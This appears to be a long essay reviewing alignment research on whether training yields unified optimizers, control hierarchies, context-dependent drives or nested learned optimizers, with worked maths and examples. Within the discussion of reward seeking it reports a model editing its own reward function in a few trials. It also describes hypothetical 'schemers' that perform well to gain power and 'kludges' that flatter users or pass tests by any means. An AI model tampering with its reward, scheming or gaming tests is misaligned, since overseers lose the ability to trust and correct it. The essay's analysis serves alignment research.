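Two controllers can act on the same quantity with different references. Suppose one has a reference of 10 and the other 20, both have a gain of 50, and neither can push harder than 100 in either direction. Between 12 and 18, both push as hard as they can in opposite directions and cancel out, so disturbances alone determine the quantity. A disturbance of 13, for example, leaves it at 13. One controller eases off only when the quantity is outside that range, which lets the other push it back.

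Powers described such a pair as acting like one controller with a "virtual reference level" between the two real ones, surrounded by a wide zone with little or no control. The warehouse robot that hovers between the dock and the charger is in this state. Powers's example is a man who wants both to be nice and to stand up for himself. He drifts between the two, and when events push him to one extreme, his reaction takes him back to the middle.

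Powers called learning "reorganization" and held that a system whose errors persist changes itself until they shrink. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) describes the method as a random walk through settings such as the gains and the definitions of what each controller perceives. In this theory, a reward is whatever reduces an error, which explains why rats stop working for sugar water once they have had enough. Alexander still found the theory of learning thin.

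The top level of the hierarchy is the hardest to change. In the preface to *Living Control Systems* (1989), a collection of his papers, Powers used this difficulty to explain why psychologists had ignored him for 30 years. He wrote that a person can't change a system concept first and adjust the rest afterwards, because everything below it has to reorganize at the same time.

Gradient descent computes a helpful direction for every parameter, whereas reorganization has to find one by trial and error. Gradient descent also reduces a loss that engineers chose, rather than errors that arise inside the organism. So we can't use Powers's account of learning to predict what gradient descent will build. Whether it builds controllers depends on how easy they are to reach by small steps that each lower the loss.

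### Why gradient descent might build controllers

For a single loop, they are. The error that remains after the loop settles is

$$r - p = \frac{r - d}{1 + G}$$

If training penalizes the square of this error, the loss is $(r-d)^2/(1+G)^2$. Its derivative with respect to $G$ is $-2(r-d)^2/(1+G)^3$, which is negative for every gain from zero upward unless $r = d$, so each small increase in gain reduces the loss. On the robot's slope, the error is 5 with no feedback, 2.5 at a gain of 1, about 0.8 at a gain of 5 and 0.1 at a gain of 50. Training can therefore raise the gain gradually without making performance worse along the way, at least until the gain is high enough to cause oscillation.

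A planner is arguably harder to reach this way, because it needs a model of the world, a source of candidate plans and a way to score them, and each is of little use without the others.

Controllers also work without an accurate model of the world. If a planner computed the motor's effort in advance and assumed a level floor, it would set the effort to 10 and the robot would roll at 15. The loop holds the speed at 9.9 with no model of the floor. If a worn motor cut the gain to 25, the speed would still be 9.8.

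Feedback controllers also need little computation. Vaniver gives the example of pressing a button with a fingertip. Finding the joint angles that reach the button with the least effort is a hard mathematical problem, and he suspects that the brain doesn't solve it. The brain could instead move each joint in whichever direction brings the finger closer and correct along the way, though the resulting path might not be the best one.

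Feedback controllers that learn from simple rules have limits. *An approach to synaptic learning for autonomous motor control* (Verduzco-Flores, Dorrell and DeSchutter, 2020) describes controllers built from simulated neurons that learned which errors should drive them. Their basic learning rules work only if a command always moves the error in the same direction. If turning left reduces the error in one place and increases it in another, the rules get inconsistent signals, and the researchers had to add reinforcement learning to adjust the controller to its context. Performance also fell as the network had to control more quantities that affected one another. The rules adjust each connection based on the activity around it and don't use gradient descent, but a network trained by gradient descent would also face the problem that a fixed response can be right in one context and wrong in another.

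All of this favors feedback loops, but it doesn't favor a hierarchy of them. For the docking robot, the two levels together set the motor's output to

$$50(0.1D - p) = 5D - 50p$$

where $D$ is the distance to the dock. A network could compute the right-hand side in one step, with a weight of 5 on distance and −50 on speed. It would drive the motor in exactly the same way, and no signal inside it would stand for a target speed. Training on docking alone has no reason to prefer the layered version.

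Layers become useful when several jobs need the same skill. If the robot must also follow workers and slow down at corners, a shared speed controller lets it learn speed control once instead of three times. Verduzco-Flores and colleagues similarly argue that putting a feedback controller underneath a reinforcement learner simplifies learning, because the learner only has to find the right target value, not every movement needed to reach it.

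Hawker's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Can Control Hierarchies be Developed and Optimised Progressively?*, compared layered controllers with flat ones. The hierarchies had no computational advantage, but tuning them one level at a time produced more consistent controllers that also did better on a problem not used in tuning. This is encouraging for hierarchies, but much of the benefit came from the order of tuning, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts all the levels at once.

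### Proportionate effort, and the trouble with looking ahead

If training did produce a control hierarchy, its behavior would differ from a maximizer's in a way that matters for safety. Vaniver compares three simple systems. A maximizer makes some quantity $x$ as large as it can. A satisficer, in the original sense of the word, spends the least effort that gets $x$ over a threshold. A basic controller applies effort

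$$u = -k(x - x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $k$ is its gain, so the effort shrinks as $x$ approaches the reference. Vaniver recalls someone suggesting that an AI in charge of street lighting might destroy the sun to stop the streets from being too bright. Vaniver replied that it might buy some umbrellas, because a controller's effort is in proportion to its error.

A response proportional to the error is less reassuring when the error is large or won't go down. The robot that presses against a fallen pallet is also matching effort to error, and a controller with high gain and a powerful motor could do a lot of damage that way. Vaniver concedes a bigger weakness, which is that a controller might call on an optimizer to find ways of reducing its error. There would then be no reason to expect a modest response, and the street-lighting controller could end up with a plan that involves the sun.

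Controllers of this kind also have no obvious way to weigh risks. A reader asked Vaniver how such a controller would choose between two gambles, each with some chance of creating new lives and some chance of killing people. Vaniver answered that designers would have to add a way to represent probabilities and a circuit to simulate the results of possible actions. The controller would then contain a search, since the circuit could keep the best plan so far and replace it whenever a simulated plan came out better. Comparing plans requires a scoring function, which Vaniver acknowledged would be the utility function of ordinary decision theory.

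Psychologists have compared perceptual control theory unfavorably on the same point with active inference, a theory in which an organism acts to make its own predictions come true. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes Parr and colleagues, who write that control has "anticipatory or feedforward aspects" in active inference but not in perceptual control theory.

A controller can look ahead a little if the quantity it perceives is a forecast. The robot could, for instance, hold its predicted charge at the end of the trip above 20% and turn back when the forecast fell below that. It still couldn't decide whether one more parcel was worth the risk. This limitation is the best reason to doubt that a pure control hierarchy could solve the hard problems Yudkowsky has in mind, where a system can't reach a good plan just by correcting errors.

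Defenders could reply that a hierarchy can include a planner at some level. Vaniver points out that enough control loops can compute any function. The Alignment Forum's entry *Perceptual Control Theory*, edited by Spiracular, Vladimir Nesov and Ruby, counts this against the theory because it hardly narrows down what minds are possible. The entry also lists complaints that the theory has no proper account of how a mind stores information. For Vaniver, the theory describes how the code divides into modules and was never meant to limit what the code can do. This defense is reasonable, and the division into modules is the part of the theory that bears on trained networks. But it means that evidence of skilled behavior supports the theory only if it also shows how the system divides up the work.

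### Layers in animals and in machines

Some of the best evidence of that kind comes from animals that have lost parts of their brains. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) reviews more than a century of it. Cats and dogs without a cortex often seem to behave normally once they recover. One early observer reported that in the first days after the operation, a cat that walks into a corner keeps pushing its head against the wall and gets out only by accident. Later it turns aside when its whiskers touch an obstacle. Male rats without a cortex can still mate and father pups.

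The upper levels do matter when something unexpected happens. Rats with damage to the motor cortex crossed a simple obstacle course as well as healthy rats when the course stayed still, but they couldn't adapt quickly when it moved under them. Damage to the motor cortex affects primates much more, and can by itself partly paralyse a monkey.

This is good evidence for what Merel and colleagues call partial autonomy, meaning that lower levels can produce useful behavior without input from above. It is weaker evidence for Powers's particular design, because the spinal cord can generate the rhythm of walking on its own, without sensation from moving limbs, and a rhythm that runs without feedback isn't controlling a perception. These layers also evolved under pressures that may be unlike those of gradient descent.

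The leading theory of movement among neuroscientists, optimal feedback control, is closer to a single optimizer. It says that the brain chooses corrections to minimize one overall cost function. Its distinctive prediction is that animals correct a disturbance only as far as the task requires. If someone's elbow is nudged while they reach for a cup, they should correct the hand's path to the cup and leave the elbow where it ends up. A stack of controllers with fixed references would correct every nudge. Powers's hierarchy can avoid this, since higher levels keep changing the references below them, but optimal feedback control predicts the pattern directly. Merel and colleagues accept the theory's main principles but object that it gives little guidance about systems that have to do many different tasks and reuse skills between them.

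Evidence from machines is mixed. Merel and colleagues describe how Heess and others trained a simple network without separate levels to run obstacle courses in simulation. It coped well with random terrain and with being pushed by people, so a network can control a complicated body without designed levels. But it had one narrow objective, and this kind of training often needs a carefully graded series of tasks. A flat network controlling a humanoid body starts by moving each joint at random, and few of those movements resemble walking.

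Merel and colleagues' alternative has two levels. Engineers first record people moving and train a separate network to imitate each short recording. They then compress these networks into one low-level network that produces human-like movement when given a short code. A high-level network, which receives information about the surroundings and the task, learns to choose the codes through reinforcement learning. This system solved problems that are very hard for flat networks. Gradient descent trained both levels, but engineers decided that there would be two, what information each would receive and what each would learn first. The codes also differ from Powers's reference signals, because a code calls up a style of movement and need not set a target value for anything the lower level perceives.

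### A hand-built hierarchy that plays Atari

Gulrez and Mansell built an agent that follows Powers much more closely. It plays Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and Pong, a simple version of table tennis. The agent has a stack of four controllers, each with a gain of 1. The top one measures the distance between paddle and ball and has a reference of zero. Each controller's error sets the reference for the one below it, and the lower three control the paddle's direction, the paddle's movement, and the pressing of the left or right button, in that order.

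The agent had no training. Over 500 games, its best scores were 862 in Breakout, where the human record is 864, and 18 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. Gulrez and Mansell list several trained agents for comparison. DQN, a well-known early one, had a best Breakout score of 401 after 10 million frames of practice and reached 21 in Pong.

The agent's best scores overstate its usual performance, though. Gulrez and Mansell report an average of a little over 400 in Breakout and a usual margin of five or six points in Pong. The agent also had a large advantage, because standard image-processing software found the ball and the paddle for it, while the trained agents had to learn from raw pixels that there was a ball to follow. Both games happen to reward keeping one distance near zero. The agent had more trouble at the end of Breakout, when one or two bricks remained and the ball fell into a repeating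 path. A player who looked ahead could aim for the last brick, but nothing in the agent's hierarchy perceives bricks. Gulrez and Mansell added random noise to break the pattern, which often made the agent lose a life.

The agent shows that a control hierarchy can play these games well. But its makers designed every level, so its success is not evidence about whether gradient descent would find such a hierarchy.

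### Few hierarchies that training found by itself

Clear cases of gradient descent building a hierarchy like Powers's without help are hard to find. Verduzco-Flores and colleagues wrote in 2020 that research on perceptual control theory had yet to produce autonomous agents close to the state of the art, and they left a hierarchical version of their own system for future work. Hawker's thesis comes closer, with an algorithm that uses a robot's experience to identify which inputs depend on which others, then stacks the controllers accordingly. From billions of possible hierarchies, it repeatedly arrived at ones that experts had already designed. But the algorithm was designed to build hierarchies, so it was unlikely to produce anything else.

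More recent work mostly gets its layers in other ways. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses AI agents that can adjust or redesign the controllers in the feedback loops they are part of. It defines five levels in advance, from fixed control laws to systems that invent new objectives while running. *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (2026) describes an AI agent that improved a controller for a simulated fish by repeatedly editing the controller's code and testing the result. The first version had a swimming motion. Later versions added feedback for steering, then a comparison with recent readings to separate lasting errors from brief ones caused by the wake, then a burst of extra turning for large corrections.

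The swimming controller supports the claim that useful feedback can build up in small steps, each improving on the last. But the agent that edited its code could draw on what people already know about control and on a library of ideas about how fish swim, while gradient descent has no such knowledge to draw on.

*Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to study how recurrent networks learn to combine strategies when their tasks have a hierarchical structure, but says that discovering hierarchical and modular organization directly from neural data "would constitute a major advance". If investigators can't yet reliably find hierarchies in recordings of brains, where they have good reason to expect them, the shortage of examples in trained networks is only weak evidence that hierarchies are absent there. But that shortage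 still leaves the case for control hierarchies resting mainly on how easy a single loop is to learn.

### Do the top references add up to one objective?

Every reference signal in the hierarchy comes from the level above, except at the top. Vaniver calls the top references "terminal goals" and suggests that genes, early experience or body chemistry could set them. In a trained network, gradient descent would set them, and they would then stay fixed while the network ran. Higher levels can retarget lower controllers just by sending them new references, but nothing inside the network can change the top references.

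If the hierarchy had a single controller at the top, that controller would be the outermost optimizer, and its objective would be to hold one perception at one value. It would work without search, and its effort would fall as it neared its target, so it would be much less alarming than the optimizer Ruthenis describes.

In Powers's model, people have several controllers at the top of the hierarchy, and animals seem to as well. Merel and colleagues note that some accounts put the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, aggression and sex among other things, at the top of the hierarchy for movement. Such a system could still be given a single objective, the sum of the squared errors of all its top controllers. For the two controllers with references of 10 and 20, the sum is smallest at 15. With no output limits and no disturbance, the pair would settle at 14.9. Doubling the second controller's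 gain would move the settling point to about 16.6, as would be expected if the objective gave the second error twice the weight. As long as neither controller reaches an output limit, the gains act as weights that trade one error against the other, and the pair behaves much like one optimizer.

With the limits back in place, the pair can no longer be described as minimizing the summed errors. Both controllers push as hard as they can, and the quantity drifts between 12 and 18 with every disturbance. A warehouse robot with separate controllers for parcels and charge could therefore make consistent trade-offs between the two on every ordinary shift, but not when a low battery and a distant charger put the controllers in conflict. An inspector who had watched only ordinary shifts would have good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the robot had a single objective.

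## The case for many context-dependent drives

Some alignment researchers expect training to produce many learned influences on behavior, each active in some situations and idle in others, with no shared objective. This would be less orderly than a control hierarchy, in which every part has a rank and higher levels set targets for lower ones.

### A lander that steers toward red

Matthew Barnett gave a simple version of this idea in *Malign generalization without internal search*. He argued that a trained agent can competently pursue the wrong thing without running an internal search with the wrong objective. His example is an agent that repeatedly classifies its situation and performs the action stored for that class, much like a switch statement in a computer program.

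His example is a simulated lunar lander. In training, the landing pad is always red, although the pair of flags around it is what makes it a landing pad. If red ground lies to the left, the agent fires its left thruster at 45% and its right at 50%. If red ground lies to the right, it swaps the two settings, and if red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. When the landing pad is blue and there is a red crater nearby, the agent steers skillfully into the crater. The agent makes the same kind of mistake as the warehouse robot that carries parcels to the east wall, but it never compares actions or scores outcomes.

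Barnett thought the same loop could be highly competent, because the stored actions could be whole subroutines for tasks such as proving a theorem or finding the fastest route to Paris. Some of these would run searches of their own, but the fault could still lie in the loop that decides which subroutine to run.

Evan Hubinger replied that this is just optimization with an objective that depends on a switch statement. He thought such a fixed objective would be easy to read off from a network's internals. He worried more about an agent whose search also changes the conditions in the switch, and he thought humans might be like this. Barnett answered with the example of a person who must become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent a single objective for both cases, but by the same method we could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of its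 own outputs.

Barnett is right that an inspector learns nothing from an invented objective like this beyond the list of cases. Hubinger's argument about capability is stronger. He suspected that only optimization produces skills robust enough to be dangerous. Barnett replied by putting searches inside the subroutines, so that his agent does plenty of search but has no outermost optimizer. The example shows only that such an agent is possible, and does little to explain why training would build one.

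### How reward could build shards

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a mechanism called shard theory, initially to explain human values. A summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Repeated often enough, this process creates a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active around friends.

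The corresponding step in a network is easy to write down. In a basic policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the network assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in situation $s$. If an action leads to reward $R$, training changes the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes this action more likely in this situation, and $R$ sets how far to move. The network doesn't need to receive $R$ as an input or represent it.

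Suppose the untrained warehouse robot happens to roll east with a parcel on its tray and reaches the dock. The update makes rolling east more likely when the tray is full. It builds on whatever the network was already computing, perhaps a crude detector for a full tray and another for the color of the east wall. On another day the robot happens to reach the charger with a low battery, and the update strengthens a different set of computations. After thousands of such events, the robot has one cluster of tendencies for parcels and another for charging.

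When both clusters are active, each raises the probability of the actions it favors, which shard theorists call bidding. A shard can also become more sophisticated. If the network develops a map and a route planner, the parcel shard could use them to find a way to the dock, and the charging shard could use the same planner at other times. *Shard Theory*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, suggests that shards in large networks could be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another, and offers this as a possible explanation of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment.

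The boundaries between shards are vague. Pope pictures a continuous spread of possible agents inside a system, with shards as the dense regions, so a network may have no exact number of shards. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, found that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain that may make value learning less local. If trained networks have something similar, their drives could be less separate than the theory suggests.

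### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner's best-known claim is that reward is not the optimization target. Reward shapes an agent's computations, but in his view that doesn't make reward what the agent wants. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before it, which concern trash. If the AI later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason for it to want to, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up trash.

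*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that could observe its own reward. It learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The researchers then paired it with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. They would have liked the agent to notice the negative reward and explore for itself, but it kept following its partner. Observing the reward was not enough to make the agent use it to guide its behavior. This is only one agent, though, and following had worked well in training.

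Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a policy that chooses actions for their reward tends to score better than one that tries to complete the task. In almost any training setup, people make mistakes when they score the results, so the action that earns the most reward sometimes differs from the one that best completes the task. The reward-seeker does better in those cases, so gradient descent should favor it over time. Christiano agreed that gradient descent doesn't always find the best policy, but he asked what would make it miss this one.

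Part of Turner's answer was that training can correct an agent only in situations it encounters. An agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry might stay out of a maze that holds a blueberry worth 100, and so never get the update that would make it seek blueberries. Another commenter said that this argument applies only to agents without foresight. An agent that can predict how a blueberry would change it can presumably also predict the reward, and the commenter expected EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model, to go straight to the blueberry.

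So the answer depends on the kind of training. If engineers build a planner that scores plans by predicted reward, reward is plausibly its target by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers this true of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner had limited his argument mainly to policy-gradient methods and suspected that the key factor was how much of an agent's computation is search at run time.

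Turner also noted that training on many tasks could favor thinking about reward over many separate drives. Each task strengthens its own computations only occasionally, but thinking about reward could be reinforced on every task, whether solving mazes or writing sonnets. In 2022 he doubted that an agent would be thinking about reward early enough for this to matter. By 2025 he had changed his mind about language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it by itself.

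As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, toward editing its own reward function. By his account, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, but weaker evidence about whether a model chooses ordinary actions for the sake of reward, which he admits nobody knows how to test reliably.

Even in principle, selection for high reward may not determine whether training produces one optimizer or many drives. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from the principle that training favors patterns of thought whose effects cause training to keep them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists three kinds of motivation that can meet this condition. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward or something close to it. A "schemer" performs well in order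 to gain power for some other long-term goal. A "kludge" is a set of separate aims, such as flattering the user and passing the tests by any means, that together happen to suit training. If all three behave identically in training, selection for reward cannot favor one over the others. Kludges are close to what shard theorists expect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of present models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

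### Would useless drives survive?

A drive could also persist even if it reduces reward. Ruthenis and one of his critics debated this using CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent was rewarded for hitting bonus objects and learned to circle a lagoon hitting them instead of finishing the race. They asked whether a habit of circling could last in a variant that rewards only winning.

The critic imagined a circuit that steers left whenever the boat is in the lagoon. Steering left keeps the boat there, so the circuit keeps triggering itself. It will stay in the network's parameters unless something overwrites it. Ruthenis replied that smaller circles mean faster wins, so training would reinforce smaller and smaller circles until none were left. The critic accepted this in theory but said real training never runs to its limit.

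A small calculation supports both of them. Let $p$ be the probability that the boat circles before it finishes. Say that a race without circling earns 1 and a race with circling earns 0.9. If a parameter $z$ controls $p$ through the standard S-shaped curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then the slope of expected reward is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = p(1-p)(0.9 - 1)$$

The slope is always negative, so training always pushes against circling, as Ruthenis said. At $p = 0.5$ it is −0.025. At $p = 0.99$ it is about −0.001, which is 25 times weaker, because the boat hardly ever tries the alternative. The push is equally weak at $p = 0.01$, when the boat rarely circles. A habit that lowers reward can therefore last a long time if the boat does it nearly always or hardly ever, and training doesn't push at all against a habit that doesn't lower reward.

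Ruthenis then made a better argument. If the boat has a taste for artful circles, training still selects only for better racing from one race to the next, so the taste survives at best in a stunted form. The machinery for inventing new strategies would develop to help the boat win. The critic answered that a network with memory could practice within a single race and improve by its own standards. Ruthenis considered this a crux, and said that if networks can easily learn to improve that way, he would have to rethink his view, probably moving toward shard theory.

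Large language models do learn within a conversation, from examples and corrections, so part of what the critic needed exists. But training rewards them for using this ability on tasks that people set. It is much less clear whether they would use it to get better at something training never rewarded, which is what matters here.

### Drives that bargain

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. Unlike shards that only influence behavior, these subagents can make agreements. The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the existing ones over how they will change. Outside incentives affect each side's bargaining power but don't fully determine the outcome. A simple goal that secured its influence early could keep it after other parts became far more intelligent,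 much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. An agent with one all-consuming goal is then an extreme case, in which the systematizing goal has overwhelming bargaining power.

Ngo has since given a reason why the parts might not merge into one maximizer. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they build an agent that maximizes $wA + (1-w)B$, where $A$ and $B$ are their shares. Alice gets the whole cake if $w$ is above one half, and Bob gets it if $w$ is below. At exactly one half, the agent is indifferent to who gets it. Letting one of them cut and the other choose is fairer, and neither has to trust the other. A reader pointed out that the weighted sum can divide the cake sensibly if each extra slice is worth less than the last. Ngo replied that both would still have reason to lie about their preferences or break the deal later. People also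 dispute whether a group of subagents can be competent without a complete ranking of its options.

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* describes a structure that recurs at every scale, from a company and its departments to a mind and its motives. He suggests that an AI trained to be both helpful and harmless might contain "smaller AIs" that track each aim, and that their interactions could change the whole. He says people handle such parts differently. Some suppress many of their motives in something like an internal dictatorship, while others look for arrangements that all their motives can accept.

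For Kulveit, the higher level is the whole that these parts make up. Unlike Powers's higher-level controllers, it need not direct the parts, and it can be weaker than they are. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has some agency as a group but hardly governs its members. The parts and the whole can also conflict, and either can gain at the other's expense.

Kulveit had no mathematics for this and said that finding some was the main task. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats agents as probability distributions and examines how several can combine into one. Statisticians have two classic rules for combining distributions. A linear pool averages the probabilities, so the whole may still choose an action that one part rules out. A logarithmic pool raises each part's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiplies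 them together, and rescales the results to sum to one. Any part with a nonzero weight can then veto an action by giving it probability zero. The same drives can therefore produce quite different behavior depending on how the network combines them.

It is hard to see how gradient descent would produce bargaining. Ngo himself points out that training changes the parts without their consent. He replies that advanced AIs could influence their own training, for instance by choosing the data or controlling what they explore. Only an already very capable system could do this, so it can't explain how the parts first came to bargain. He also has no settled account of what would make their agreements binding. It is therefore more plausible that drives might develop into coalitions than that training builds coalitions directly.

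### What the warehouse robot should do

When a robot that runs on drives has a low battery and a parcel waiting, its choice between them can depend on whether it can see the parcel. For example, the low battery might pull it toward the charger with a strength of 2, while the parcel pulls it toward the dock with a strength of 3 when visible but only 1 when hidden behind a shelf. The robot would then go to the dock if it could see the parcel and to the charger if it couldn't. An outermost optimizer that remembers the parcel would make the same choice in both cases.

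The opposite test keeps those cues fixed and changes how much charging would help deliveries. If the shift were about to end, a robot that optimizes for parcels delivered would skip charging, but a robot with drives would charge as usual unless it had been trained to respond to the clock. Engineers could also weaken the charging drive inside the network and check whether deliveries continue normally, much as researchers have tried to adjust single influences inside a network trained on mazes.

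The view would be hard to defend if the robot ignored irrelevant cues and responded to the stakes in buildings very unlike those in training, and harder still if engineers found one component that set the aim of both delivering and charging. Consistent behavior alone would be weaker evidence, because a defender could say that the drives balanced one another. That reply could explain any behavior unless the defender identified the drives beforehand and predicted how the robot's choices would shift when engineers strengthened one of them.

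## The case for optimizers inside optimizers

Gradient descent is an optimizer that works from outside the network it trains, so any optimizer the network learns is already the product of another. On the nested view, this layering can continue inside the network, where a learned optimizer may produce or call on further optimizers, each with its own objective and time scale. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher controller sends targets to a lower one for as long as both are running. Nesting can also be looser, with an outer process shaping an inner one that then runs without it.

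People are the familiar example of optimizers inside optimizers. Natural selection acts over generations and favors genes that spread. It produced brains that learn over a lifetime, guided by things like hunger, pain and affection. Those brains can also deliberate for a few minutes, as when someone who has missed a train compares the bus with a taxi. The objective of that deliberation is to get home by seven, which natural selection never favored as such.

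### Slow feedback outside, fast feedback inside

The writer Gwern gives a general reason for this pattern in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. If the only feedback a business got was whether it had gone bankrupt, its staff would have one bit of information for judging millions or billions of decisions. If the company failed, nobody could tell whether the cause was, say, the accountant or the choice of city. Selection among many such companies would still favor good decisions on average, but very slowly and at great expense.

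Bankruptcy is a useful signal because it measures what matters for survival. Gwern calls this kind of outer loss "ground-truth". An inner process, such as a brain or a planning department, learns much faster because it has richer signals, but those signals can be misleading, so the outer process acts as a check on it.

This argument applies only partly to gradient descent, which has a slope for every parameter to guide it. But a network's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. If the warehouse robot then meets a floor more slippery than any in training, only a process inside its network can adapt. Training with enough such surprises should therefore favor networks that learn while they run.

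Gwern also notes that once evolution has designed a human, it "plays no role at 'runtime'". Natural selection doesn't direct anyone's decisions about buses and taxis, and gradient descent likewise plays no part in what a finished network does. One outer objective can therefore shape a system's whole design without any single objective governing the system when it runs. The nested warehouse robot is different because its outer process keeps picking jobs during the shift. That process would be an outermost optimizer if the route planner always worked toward the jobs it picked.

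### A maze with three objectives

The forum post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* describes how objectives could change from one level to the next. In its example, engineers train an agent to reach the exit of a maze, and the exit is always at position (10, 10) during training. The agent learns to head for (10, 10) even when the exit is elsewhere. While running, it devises a route-finding procedure that instead maximizes distance from the origin.

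If the maze is a ten-by-ten square with the origin at one corner, all three objectives lead to the same place. In a larger maze, they lead to different places. The point (14, 3) is about 14.3 from the origin and (10, 10) is about 14.1, so the innermost procedure would rank (14, 3) higher, even though it is eight units from the position the agent is trying to reach. The post compares this to the game of telephone, because each level's objective may be less closely related to the original than the one before.

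The drift is not inevitable. As the post points out, a competent optimizer has a strong incentive not to create another powerful optimizer with different goals, and an incompetent one can't create any. The risk comes from systems that can build an optimizer but can't control it. According to the post, a network is unlikely to create a new optimizer within its own computations, and new optimizers would instead appear when people let a model write and run its own programs. Coding agents now do that routinely, but a program that an agent writes deliberately and can test is less likely to have an unintended objective than one that arises by accident.

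In July 2023 the post's author added a note calling it "pretty confused and confusing". The author mainly regretted advising people to avoid learned optimizers altogether, which had come to sound like advice never to build powerful AI. The maze still illustrates how objectives can diverge, but it is a thought experiment and gives no evidence that training would produce three levels.

### How one attention layer can take a gradient step

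Much better evidence comes from in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so any learning must happen in its temporary internal signals.

A transformer represents each piece of its input, called a token, as a list of numbers. An attention layer updates a token with information from the others. It computes a query from the token it is updating, and a key and a value from each of the tokens it draws on. It multiplies each key by the query to get a score, then adds up the values, each weighted by its key's score. Before adding them up, standard attention passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores.

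Suppose the prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then a new input $x$. The task is to fit a line $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. With $N$ examples, the squared loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$ the slope of the loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = -5$. One gradient step of size 0.4 gives $w = 0 - 0.4 \times (-5) = 2$, so the prediction for any $x$ is the correct value, $2x$.

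Now let a linear attention layer use each example's input as its key, each example's output as its value, and $x$ as the query. Let it also multiply the result by the step size divided by the number of examples, $0.4/2 = 0.2$. Its output is

$$0.2\,\big[\,2\,(1 \cdot x) + 4\,(2 \cdot x)\,\big] = 2x$$

For $x = 3$, the scores are 3 and 6, the weighted sum is 30, and the output is 6. The layer makes the same prediction that a gradient step would have produced, without computing $w$.

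The step reaches the best weight exactly only because 0.4 suits these inputs. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step size gives a weight of 4, although the best weight is still 2. The step size is part of the layer's parameters, so training has to find one that works well on average.

### Evidence that training finds this method

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) introduced the construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and tested whether training arrives at it. They trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, usually with ten examples of ten input numbers each. On 10,000 fresh problems, its predictions were nearly identical to those of a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one gradient step. After they corrected for scale, a layer with the average of the trained and hand-set weights performed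 just as well, which would be surprising if the two layers worked in different ways.

The two layers also got worse by the same amount when the researchers made the inputs larger than any in training, as expected with a fixed step size. This match is stronger evidence than good performance, because two different methods that agree in training would probably fail differently outside it.

Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to make the problem easier to solve. Training by gradient descent had thus produced a learning method somewhat better than plain gradient descent.

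In most of these experiments, though, the researchers trained the networks specifically to learn regressions from examples, and they combined each input and its answer in one token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to how language models learn by training transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest version, each element was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise, and every sequence had a new random matrix. The network couldn't memorize the matrices, so it had to infer each one from the sequence so far.

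A single linear attention layer again learned to take one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the trained weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head. In their first layer, standard seven-layer transformers learned to join each element to the one before it, which gave the later layers a set of inputs and answers to learn from. As the sequence got longer, the transformers' errors fell almost exactly as they would under seven steps of the method the theory predicts. The researchers had tuned that method to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers.

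The evidence for the full transformers is less direct than for the linear layers, whose method can be read from the weights. It rests on matching error curves and on probes, simple readouts that researchers train to recover a quantity from a network's internal signals. Another algorithm with similar accuracy might pass some of the same tests. The result is still the clearest case of a learned optimizer that nobody designed, and von Oswald and colleagues describe it as a toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues had predicted.

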